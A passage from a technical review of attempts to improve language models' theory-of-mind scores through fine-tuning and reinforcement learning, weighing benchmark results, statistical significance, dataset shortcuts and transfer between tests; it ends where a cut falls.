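Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 79,700 question-answer pairs about bare plots and prose stories. They left out plots and stories with secret watchers or distracted characters, and the training text contained no step-by-step reasoning.

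| Test | Before | After | Change | Similarity to the training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% | +27 | Uses three of the same actions: entering, leaving and moving an object |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% | +29 | Similar actions, but beliefs up to fourth-order instead of second-order |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% | +6 | Also has unnoticed changes to objects, but in different everyday stories |
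| OpenToM (macro F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | +0.07 | Also has moved objects, but adds personalities and feelings |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% | −0.1 | Also asks who knows about a topic, but in long conversations |

Accuracy rises most on Hi-ToM, but guessing contributes much less to scores there than on ToMi. The share of questions the model answers without guessing, estimated with the earlier formula, rises by about 54 points on ToMi, 31 on Hi-ToM and 12 on BigToM. The gain therefore shrinks as the test becomes less like the training stories.

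Sclar and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of questions in each test. The gains on ToMi and Hi-ToM would be significant even with 100 independent questions per test. The 6-point gain on BigToM would need about 365, and the test plausibly had that many because the full benchmark has 5,000. But the paper describes only one trained model. If scores varied between training runs as much as the Greek model's did, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a 6-point gain could be due to chance no matter how many questions the test had.

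The FANToM result is weak evidence either way. The score is so far below chance for individual questions that it must be the all-correct score, which counts a set of questions only if every answer is right. A model can improve considerably and still get nearly every set wrong. Sclar and colleagues attribute the result to length, since the training examples had at most 300 tokens and FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000.

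Training on the benchmarks themselves provides a comparison for these gains. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers from each benchmark and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. Scores rose by 20 points on ToMi, 22 on Hi-ToM and 13 on BigToM. ExploreToM's stories raised ToMi and Hi-ToM scores at least as much as this training did, but raised BigToM scores only about half as much. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Oh and colleagues used far fewer training examples. Still, it suggests that ToMi is close to an in-distribution test for a model trained on ExploreToM.

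The training lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, from 69% to 67%. If measured on the full test of about 14,000 questions, a drop this large would be statistically significant.

### How many stories should need theory of mind?

Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about. For example, "Where will David search?" is interesting if Sarah would search somewhere else. If all the characters believe the same thing, a model can answer by tracking only the object.

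ExploreToM trained five more models on 85,000 examples each, with at least one interesting question in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories. ToMi accuracy was much higher for models trained on a larger share of these stories. Randomly generated plots would be poor training material by this standard, since only 13% to 32% of them contained an interesting question, depending on the number of characters and moves.

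This makes sense, because a model trained only on stories in which everyone agrees can learn to ignore who saw what. The result shows that the mix of training stories matters for questions of this kind. But ToMi was the only outside test in this experiment, and its plots use the same actions as the training stories, so the model may have learned a pattern that also fits ToMi rather than how to reason about beliefs in general.

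Adding written reasoning to the training examples doesn't reliably help either. Oh and colleagues also trained models to write a rule before each answer, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Compared with training on answers alone, this lowered accuracy in 15 of 20 combinations of model size and benchmark. On ToMi, accuracy fell by between 8.5 and 21.6 points.

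### ToMATO: gains on new scenarios, losses on another test

In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) generated conversations instead of stories. Two copies of a language model play characters, and before speaking, each writes down a thought that the other can't see. In one conversation, Liam offers to help Ethan with his restaurant's finances, and the model playing Ethan writes that Liam seems concerned and annoyed. That thought becomes the correct answer to a question about how Ethan thinks Liam feels, and thoughts from elsewhere in the conversation become the three wrong options.

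They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 7,000 such examples. The conversation scenarios came from eight sources, four of which they used for training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, sources used in training | 50.3% | 74.6% |
| ToMATO, other sources | 44.8% | 67.9% |
| SocialIQa | 63.9% | 46.7% |

SocialIQa asks about everyday social situations and gives three options per question, so guessing would score 33%. ToMATO has thousands of questions and SocialIQa has about 2,000, so all three changes are far larger than chance would explain. Shinoda and colleagues interpret the fall on SocialIQa as overfitting to ToMATO.

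The new sources changed the scenarios, but the same model wrote the conversations and thoughts, and the questions used the same templates. That may be why the two ToMATO gains are almost equal. The fine-tuned model improved on the ToMATO questions from the new sources, which included SocialIQa, but got worse on SocialIQa's own questions, so unfamiliar scenarios are unlikely to be the main problem.

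However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two models were scored differently. The original model saw the four options and picked a letter. For the fine-tuned model, Shinoda and colleagues removed the options from the prompt and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. As the two SimpleToM papers show, the choice between these scoring methods can matter more than any intervention. Scoring the original model both ways would have shown how much of the change came from training.

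### Near-perfect scores from very small models

A fine-tuned model can also score well by exploiting regularities in the questions. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, reviewed 16 papers that introduced or used theory-of-mind datasets. Fewer than half included "machine validation", meaning checks for patterns that a program could exploit but a person would probably not notice. All the papers that reported models outperforming people had omitted these checks.

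Soubki and Rambow then fine-tuned three small, old models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base) on four of the datasets. These models have 110 to 248 million parameters, at most about a thirtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Dataset and question type | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| SimpleToM, awareness | 100% |
| SimpleToM, judgment | 100% |
| SimpleToM, behaviour | 96.6% |
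| BigToM, initial belief not stated | 96.7% |
| BigToM, initial belief stated | 92.8% |
| Common-ToM (real conversations) | 61.3% |
| FANToM, yes/no | 65.8% |
| FANToM, multiple choice | 49.3% |

The SimpleToM scores are perfect because the benchmark has no true-belief stories, so a model only has to learn to give the same answer every time.

A model can't do well on BigToM by always giving the same answer. But BigToM contains many versions of each story, and Soubki and Rambow mention keeping related questions in the same split only for SimpleToM. If versions of one BigToM story appeared in both the training and test data, the models could have recognised the story.

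A low score for a small model doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. All three of Soubki and Rambow's models scored at chance on FANToM's multiple-choice questions, but Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut that works on some of them. When one of two options says that the text "does not provide" the information, the other is always correct. Soubki and Rambow's models read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed parts of the longer conversations.

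Their review also can't separate the effect of shortcuts from that of easier tests, since authors who skip the checks may have written easier tests, as Soubki and Rambow acknowledge. In either case, a high score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of theory of mind. Oh and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B rose from 78.2% to 91.2% on BigToM, which is clearly significant on their 950 test questions. Yet GPT-2, a model from 2019, reached more than 97% after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model's score should therefore be compared with its own score before training and with the scores of a small fine-tuned model and of simple rules.

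### Shortcuts in ExploreToM

Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to suggest such rules, then wrote them as code and tested them. On ExploreToM, two rules together answered 87% of the questions correctly. The first is to answer questions about a room with the only room mentioned, or the most prominent one, and the second is to answer questions about a container with the last container mentioned. In the story about the prototype, the second rule gives the right answers about Sarah and Mark and is wrong only about David. Adding a third rule, for questions about where the object was at the beginning, raised accuracy to 91%.

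These simple rules can work even on stories that ExploreToM chose for their difficulty, because its search selects plots that a language model gets wrong for any reason. Much of GPT-4o's difficulty was in keeping track of objects and people, since it answered 58% of the interesting questions correctly but only 37% of the others.

Zhong and colleagues also report that one rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions. For "Where does A think B thinks C thinks the object is?", the rule ignores B and C and gives the object's location when A left. Two rules answer 75% of ToMi questions, but this is a weaker criticism because those questions are about where the object really is or where it started, not about beliefs.

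### Does the training transfer?

Sclar and colleagues' model improved on BigToM and OpenToM as well as on ToMi and Hi-ToM. These gains on outside benchmarks are some evidence of transfer, because a model that had learned only rules about rooms and containers should not improve on tests where those rules don't apply. For example, naming the last container doesn't help answer which milk Noor thinks is in her pitcher.

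The model could also have learned something other than reasoning about beliefs, such as how to give short answers in the expected form. Sclar and colleagues trained a good control for this, a model that saw the same kind of stories without any interesting questions, but they reported only its ToMi score. If the control had gained as much on BigToM, practice with beliefs could not explain the improvement.

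In 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested transfer more directly, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on answers alone. They averaged the scores over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46.3% | 76.0% |
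| OpenToM, first-order only | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7% | 65.3% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% |

The Hi-ToM result contradicts Sclar and colleagues' 29-point gain. If Zhong and colleagues used all 600 questions, their 9-point loss has an unpaired p-value of about 0.001. A 3-billion-parameter model lost 6 points, and reinforcement learning on the same data lowered scores by similar amounts. Zhong and colleagues attribute the losses to the shortcuts in ExploreToM, but shortcuts alone can't explain why one group found a large gain and the other a loss. The groups used different models, and probably different selections of stories and different prompts, and transfer from ExploreToM to Hi-ToM evidently depends on such details.

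The models trained on OpenToM did well when the setting changed or the questions involved more deeply nested beliefs, but much worse on other benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues also rewrote OpenToM stories to reverse the correct answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike". Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, so the model relied partly on cues that the rewriting broke. But it must also have used the changed words, because these scores mean that it got both versions right for at least 49.1% of the stories, or 59% of those it had originally answered correctly.

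Other training data may transfer better. *ZenGen* (2026) reports gains on five tests of social reasoning, but its training combined fine-tuning with two other methods, so the contribution of fine-tuning is unknown. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. The user has goals, beliefs and moods that change during the conversation. A model that can see these hidden states writes the assistant's replies, and the trained model learns to produce the same replies from the conversation alone.

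Wang and colleagues kept ToMi and BigToM out of the training data, and the training conversations didn't resemble Sally-Anne stories, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still improved on ToMi and both BigToM tasks. Qwen's largest reported gain was 13 points, on BigToM questions about what a character believes given what the character has seen. About 115 independent questions would be enough to make a gain of that size significant. These gains are better evidence of transfer than ExploreToM's gains on ToMi, because the models can't have learned the tests' plots from the training data. But the training data included multiple-choice questions about the simulated users, so practice with the answer format may have helped.

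The benefit also depended on the model. OLMo-3-7B, trained on the same data, improved on ToMi but did worse on both BigToM tasks.

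## Reinforcement learning: high scores and disputed transfer

Several groups have also tried to improve theory of mind with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answering correctly instead of showing it the correct answers. They agree that this greatly raises scores on tests that resemble the training questions, but disagree about whether the improvement carries over to other tests.

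### How the training works

In each training step, the model reads a story and a question and writes several outputs, usually 8 or 16, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Each output must give the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked parts. A program gives a format reward if the parts are marked correctly and a correctness reward if the answer matches the answer key. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that outputs with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

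In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the average covers only the outputs for the same question. If the *G* outputs earn rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G, the advantage of output *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*)/(standard deviation of *r*).

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each output 1 point for the right format and −1 otherwise, plus 2 points for the right answer and −2 otherwise. A correctly formatted output earns 3 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose 4 of 16 such outputs for one question are right. The average reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

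The update increases the average over the outputs of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits ρᵢ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing by making a good output much more probable in a single step. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

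REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, compares each reward with the average over a whole batch of questions, so a right answer to an easy question can count as above average even if the model always gets that question right.

### Large gains, with or without reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including 7B-1M, a version for very long texts. The training set had 2,000 new questions from the Hi-ToM generator, none above third order, and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. They left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions because "yes" was correct far more often than "no", and in early runs this bias kept models from learning to reason correctly. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers to the same questions.

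| Model | Hi-ToM: before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | ToMi: before | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7B | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 7B-1M | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

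Every gain in the table is at least 19 points, which is too large to be due to chance with 600 questions on Hi-ToM and almost 6,000 on ToMi. The models trained by reinforcement learning also scored between 83% and 95% on 600 new fourth-order questions, compared with between 18% and 29% before, although they had never trained on fourth-order questions.

These results provide little evidence about transfer to different kinds of test, because the same program generated the Hi-ToM training and test stories, and ToMi's plots use the same actions as ExploreToM's. The gains do carry over to a different writing style. After training only on ExploreToM's bare plots, the 7B-1M model's score on the prose versions rose from 41.5% to 77.2%.

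Fine-tuning scored higher than reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM at all five model sizes. For the 0.5B and 3B models, the choice of test questions alone would not explain the difference. But Lu and colleagues report only one run for each condition, and their tests with less data suggest that scores vary a lot between runs. The 7B-1M model scored 80.5% on Hi-ToM after fine-tuning on 800 examples, 68.0% after 1,600 and 86.5% after 3,200. More data should not lower the score by 12 points, so random variation between runs may be larger than any of the differences between the two methods.

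Reinforcement learning damaged other abilities much less than fine-tuning did. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it lowered each model's score by less than 3 points, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell almost to zero. The fine-tuned models had been trained to give answers with no working, which may be why they could no longer solve problems that need several steps.

### What happened to the written reasoning

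As the 1.5B model's Hi-ToM score nearly doubled, its responses became 88.4% shorter. In one example, the 0.5B model's entire reasoning was the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and report it for models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. The 7B models kept writing longer responses. GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning of the 7B-1M model at 0.72 out of 1 after training, up from 0.52. But the 3B model's rating also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60, so "collapse" describes that model poorly.

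Lu and colleagues also gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini. With reasoning from the 7B-1M model, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, and it still scored 77.3% after they removed the concluding sentence. They take this as evidence that the reasoning contains inferences another model can use. However, the answer can still appear in the remaining text. In one printed example, the 7B-1M model writes three times that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope before concluding that Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks the same. GPT-4o-mini could have picked the location mentioned most often.

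The small models' short outputs show that high scores on these tests don't require written reasoning. The results from the fine-tuned models support this too, because their training included no reasoning. The short outputs do not prove that the small models ignore beliefs, since a model can do some reasoning internally without writing it down.

### Seven training mixes and no clear transfer

Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested transfer more thoroughly in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE++ on all seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 training questions from each dataset. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They did not train any model on OpenToM or on FANToM's list questions, which ask for everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question about it.

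| Training data | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 60.5% | 20.5% | 40.6% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| None, step by step | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
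| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Scores rise steeply only on datasets that the model trained on. The largest rise is on FANToM, from 20.5% to more than 90%, partly because the untrained model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must have been systematically choosing the wrong option, and training that reversed this tendency would produce a very large gain.

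On OpenToM, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Since they write out their reasoning, the fair comparison is with the untrained model's step-by-step score of 59.2%. The best mix is 2.6 points higher. With 600 questions, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.618 × 0.382/600 + 0.592 × 0.408/600) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. That gives a *z* of 0.9 and a p-value of 0.36, and even this flatters the result, because it takes the best of seven models. A paired test would probably not change the conclusion. If its standard error were close to that of a single score, about 2 points, the p-value would still be 0.19.

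The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 8.1, so this comparison alone can't rule out moderate transfer. But the average of all seven mixes is 59.9%, only 0.7 points above the untrained model, which makes a general gain of 8 points unlikely.

One OpenToM result hints at transfer. The model trained on FANToM got 90% of the first-order location questions right, compared with 79% for the untrained model. With 100 questions, the unpaired p-value is 0.03, but across seven mixes and several question types, at least one difference this large could easily arise by chance.

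FANToM's list questions are about the same kind of conversation as its two-option questions but need a different kind of answer. Training on FANToM raised accuracy on the two-option questions by more than 60 points, while the score on the list questions fell slightly. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model did not learn a representation of each character's beliefs that it could use to answer different kinds of question.

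Some training mixes also lowered scores on other benchmarks. The Hi-ToM score fell from 44.4% to 37.1% after training on ExploreToM alone (p ≈ 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

### When fourth-order questions become the easiest

Models and people usually find questions harder as the order of belief rises. After reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM, this pattern reversed:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
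|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, step by step | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| All four orders | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The percentages imply 120 questions per order, which makes the gap between 73.3% and 94.2% about 4.6 standard errors and the fall from 65.8% to 35.0% about 5, so both are statistically significant. The model trained on the first three orders gained 60 points on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, but its 7.5-point gain on first-order questions is not significant (p = 0.21). Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was "hacking" regularities in the stories. Zhong and colleagues also found higher accuracy on the higher orders after training on Hi-ToM, with above 95% on the third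 and fourth orders and 89.5% on the first two.

The structure of the simplest Hi-ToM stories suggests how this could happen. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan and Eve are in a kitchen with a cake. They leave one at a time, in that order, and each may move the cake before going. Dan saw Ben leave, so he thinks Ben believes the cake is wherever it was at that moment. Ben knows of no later moves, so he thinks Dan believes it is there too. If nobody returns or lies, the answer to a question of any order is the object's location at the first departure by any character named in the question.

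(Zhong and colleagues describe the Hi-ToM shortcut as the location when the outermost character left. In the question about what Dan thinks Ben thinks, that would be Dan, and the answer would be wrong if anyone moved the cake after Ben left. The rule they actually tested was probably closer to the one above.)

A cruder rule would ignore the names in the question and always give the object's location when the first person in the story left. This is right whenever the question names that person. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so if the names are random, it includes the first to leave 80% of the time. For third-, second- and first-order questions, the figures are 60%, 40% and 20%. The rule's accuracy would be somewhat higher than this, because the correct answer is sometimes the same location even when that person isn't named. The model trained only on fourth-order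 questions scored 85.8%, 73.3%, 52.5% and 35.0% in the same order, which fits the rule well. Nobody has tested whether the model uses the rule, and Hi-ToM's longer stories and lies complicate the calculation. But it would explain why training on the hardest questions badly hurt performance on the easiest, since a model can get most fourth-order questions right without using the names.

This could also explain the reversal in the model trained on the first three orders. If that model uses the names but sometimes mixes up who left when, its mistakes will matter less at higher orders, where more combinations of names lead to the same answer. Lies may also contribute, because a private lie late in the story can change what one character believes but seldom affects a long chain of beliefs that starts with someone who never heard it.

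An audit by You et al. supports this account. The correct answer matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location on 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, compared with 50% of its first-order questions. ExploreToM has a similar weakness, since only 6.6% of its second-order questions depend on two separate events.

"Hacking" is therefore only partly accurate. Ignoring the names is a shortcut, but finding the first named character to leave is a correct way to solve simple stories without simulating four minds.

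### Training on data without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach theory of mind if the training data is better. They excluded datasets with shortcuts rather than repairing them. A dataset failed if any of the simple rules they tested beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer by at least 20 points, with p < 0.05. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted whether it was correct.

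Four of the eight datasets failed: ToMi and all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets that combine text with video passed. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets that passed may still contain shortcuts, because a rule that nobody thought of could work.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared it with the same model after fine-tuning on answers alone.

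| Trained on | Tested on | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM in new settings | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM with answers reversed | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, first-order | ToMATO, second-order | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
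| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in every row. On OpenToM itself, it did better only on second-order and attitude questions, and the two methods tied at 95% on first-order questions. The 6-point overall difference has an unpaired p-value of about 0.001 if the test had 700 questions, as the printed averages suggest. That p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Zhong and colleagues don't report how much their three runs differed. If the standard deviation between runs were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, the difference would not be significant.

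The reversed stories are the best evidence that the model uses a story's content. The scores imply that the model trained by reinforcement learning also got the reversed version right for at least 79% of the stories it had originally answered correctly, compared with at least 59% for the fine-tuned model.

A version trained with video on scenes in an apartment also did nearly as well in new settings. Its score fell from 83.3% to an average of 80.9% in places such as a medieval castle and outer space, while the fine-tuned version's score fell from 74.3% to 67.0%.

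In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on OpenToM only when the model wrote out its reasoning. When it answered directly, it scored 78.7%, below the fine-tuned model. On ExploreToM the order reversed. Reinforcement learning with direct answers scored 96.1%, fine-tuning 95.8%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning 94.3%. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning did at least as well as reinforcement learning on similar data. Reasoning adds little when a simple rule gives the answer, and it can introduce errors.

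### Does this answer the 2025 result?

The studies agree where they overlap, as both found that reinforcement learning on ExploreToM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's Hi-ToM score by 7 or 8 points. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is also plausible, because every dataset in Sarangi and Salam's training mixes failed the audit.

But the experiments don't isolate shortcuts as the cause. Zhong and colleagues trained on 2,800 OpenToM questions, compared with 900 per dataset in the earlier study, and used a different algorithm and a learning rate (which scales each weight change) 40 times as high. A cleaner test would train one model on OpenToM and another on an equal amount of ExploreToM data with identical settings, then test both on ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues report only the result for OpenToM training.

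The gains on other datasets are also modest. The 2.9-point gain on ToMATO would need about 2,000 independent questions to be significant in an unpaired test. Part of it may also come from writing out reasoning, since it is unclear whether the untrained model did so when it scored 67.5%. In Sarangi and Salam's experiment, a step-by-step prompt alone added almost 4 points on OpenToM. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger, but simple rules answer most of that dataset's questions. Training on OpenToM could have made the model better at naming an object's latest location without making it better at tracking beliefs.

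A gain of 2.9 points would also fall within the interval for Sarangi and Salam's best mix. The two papers reach opposite conclusions, but their measurements of transfer between datasets are statistically compatible. Zhong and colleagues have much better evidence of transfer within a dataset, both to new settings and from first-order to second-order questions.

Their experiments stop at second-order theory of mind because they found no higher-order dataset without severe shortcuts. HopToM (You et al.) now goes up to fifth order, so researchers could test the higher orders.

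### Rewarding better reasoning

Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write if-then rules before answering, instead of reasoning freely. They had also tried these rules in fine-tuning. Across five Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters and four benchmarks, average accuracy was 45.5% before training, 66.7% after fine-tuning on answers, 67.0% after reinforcement learning with free reasoning, and 74.2% after reinforcement learning with rules. The 7.2-point advantage of rules over free reasoning has a 95% interval of 6.2 to 8.4 points.

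However, most of that advantage probably doesn't come from the rules. Before reinforcement learning, only the models in the rule condition had a short round of fine-tuning, on up to 100 examples per benchmark with rules written by GPT-5 mini. Without this fine-tuning, writing rules beat free reasoning by only 0.8 points. A fair comparison would also fine-tune the free-reasoning models on some good examples first.

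The reward didn't depend on whether a rule made sense, and the smallest models often wrote nonsensical ones, such as "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." Oh and colleagues also trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmarks, so their results don't measure transfer to new kinds of test.

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, did test transfer, with a reward that also covers the reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models on 700 difficult questions written and checked by experts. In simplified form, the reward is

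format × (correct answer + quality of reasoning) × length.

GPT-4o judges whether the reasoning moves in order from social cues to their interpretation, then to the characters' goals and a response. A separately trained model judges whether each stage is faithful to the story. The length term penalizes repetition and reasoning that is too short or too long. Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct answer with rambling reasoning receives a low reward.

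The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on six tests that played no part in its training.

| Test | Before | Reward for format and answer only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| SimpleToM | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 88.9% | 87.6% |
| SocialIQa (everyday situations) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
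| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

These results look like the strongest evidence of transfer from reinforcement learning, but three of the largest gains have other possible explanations. The 15.8-point gain on Hi-ToM is more than five times its standard error, and most of the gains on other tests appear even when the reward ignores the quality of the reasoning.

On SimpleToM, every character lacks the key information. The training questions include changes that a character doesn't see, so the model may have learned to assume that characters don't know things. The MotiveBench gain depends on an unusually low starting score. The untrained model scored 79.3% with its built-in reasoning switched off, and measured from that score, the gain would be less than half as large.

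The Hi-ToM gain may come largely from shorter reasoning. Without the length term, the model scored 62.7%, about the same as with only the format and answer reward, and its reasoning was about 250% longer than with all the rewards. Removing either of the two quality terms lowered the score by less than 2 points. Gong and colleagues had already reached almost the same score by stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early, without any training.

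A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, gained 9.7 points on Hi-ToM when trained with all the rewards. When rewarded only for format and answer, it lost 3.3 points, a change that could be due to chance.

Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. *ZenGen* reports gains for models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning was only one of its three training methods. *ToMAS* (2026) bases its rewards on recorded failures in teams of AI agents instead of invented stories, but its training experiment is only exploratory.

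## Differences in pretraining: model size, amount of text and instruction training

All the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments started from models already pretrained on huge amounts of text. Because pretraining is expensive, most of the evidence on what it contributes comes from comparing models that companies and institutes have released.

Released models usually differ in several ways at once. If a 70-billion-parameter model from one company beats a 7-billion-parameter model from another, the cause could be its size, the amount or kind of pretraining text, or the training after pretraining. Comparing models within one family, which the same developer built in much the same way, rules out some of these explanations. The cleanest comparison is between a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, because both have the same size and pretraining.

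### Base models and their instruction-trained versions

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that theory of mind does not emerge automatically in large pretrained models. A year later, Max van Duijn and colleagues compared four base models and seven instruction-trained models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. Van Dijk (2025) reprints the experiment in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*. The tests included Sally-Anne stories, questions about nested mental states, and stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them.

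No base model reached the children's average across all the tests, while GPT-4 and some other large instruction-trained models matched or exceeded it. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction training helps a model take another person's perspective because it rewards cooperative communication.

Three of the four base models did beat the children on first-order Sally-Anne stories. The children's scores were low, partly because they had to type an explanation as well as an answer. The base models also took a somewhat different test, in which they completed sentences instead of answering questions. On the Sally-Anne stories, they had to explain the correct answer even if they had given a wrong one.

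Hu and colleagues object that only Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version allowed a controlled comparison. The other models also differed in size or design, so instruction training may not have caused the gap. The instruction-trained Falcon failed every second-order Sally-Anne question. This is only weak evidence against instruction training as the explanation, because the model is small and there were only three such stories.

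*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) later did find a sharp difference between models of the same size. It used second-order questions such as: Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is actually red, so what colour does Anna think Ben thinks it is? The base version of Qwen2.5-7B tended to name the cup's real colour, while the instruction-trained version was much more accurate. From further tests with solved examples in the prompt, Steele and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects both ability and the way the question is asked.

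### Forty-one models on one false-belief test

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight (downloadable) models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. It used 12 stories from an earlier experiment. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model has to continue it. Each story has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions vary what the character saw, the final sentence, and the order in which the text mentions the two places. In half the passages, the character sees the move (true belief), so a model that always names the original place scores 50%.

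For each passage, the researchers calculated

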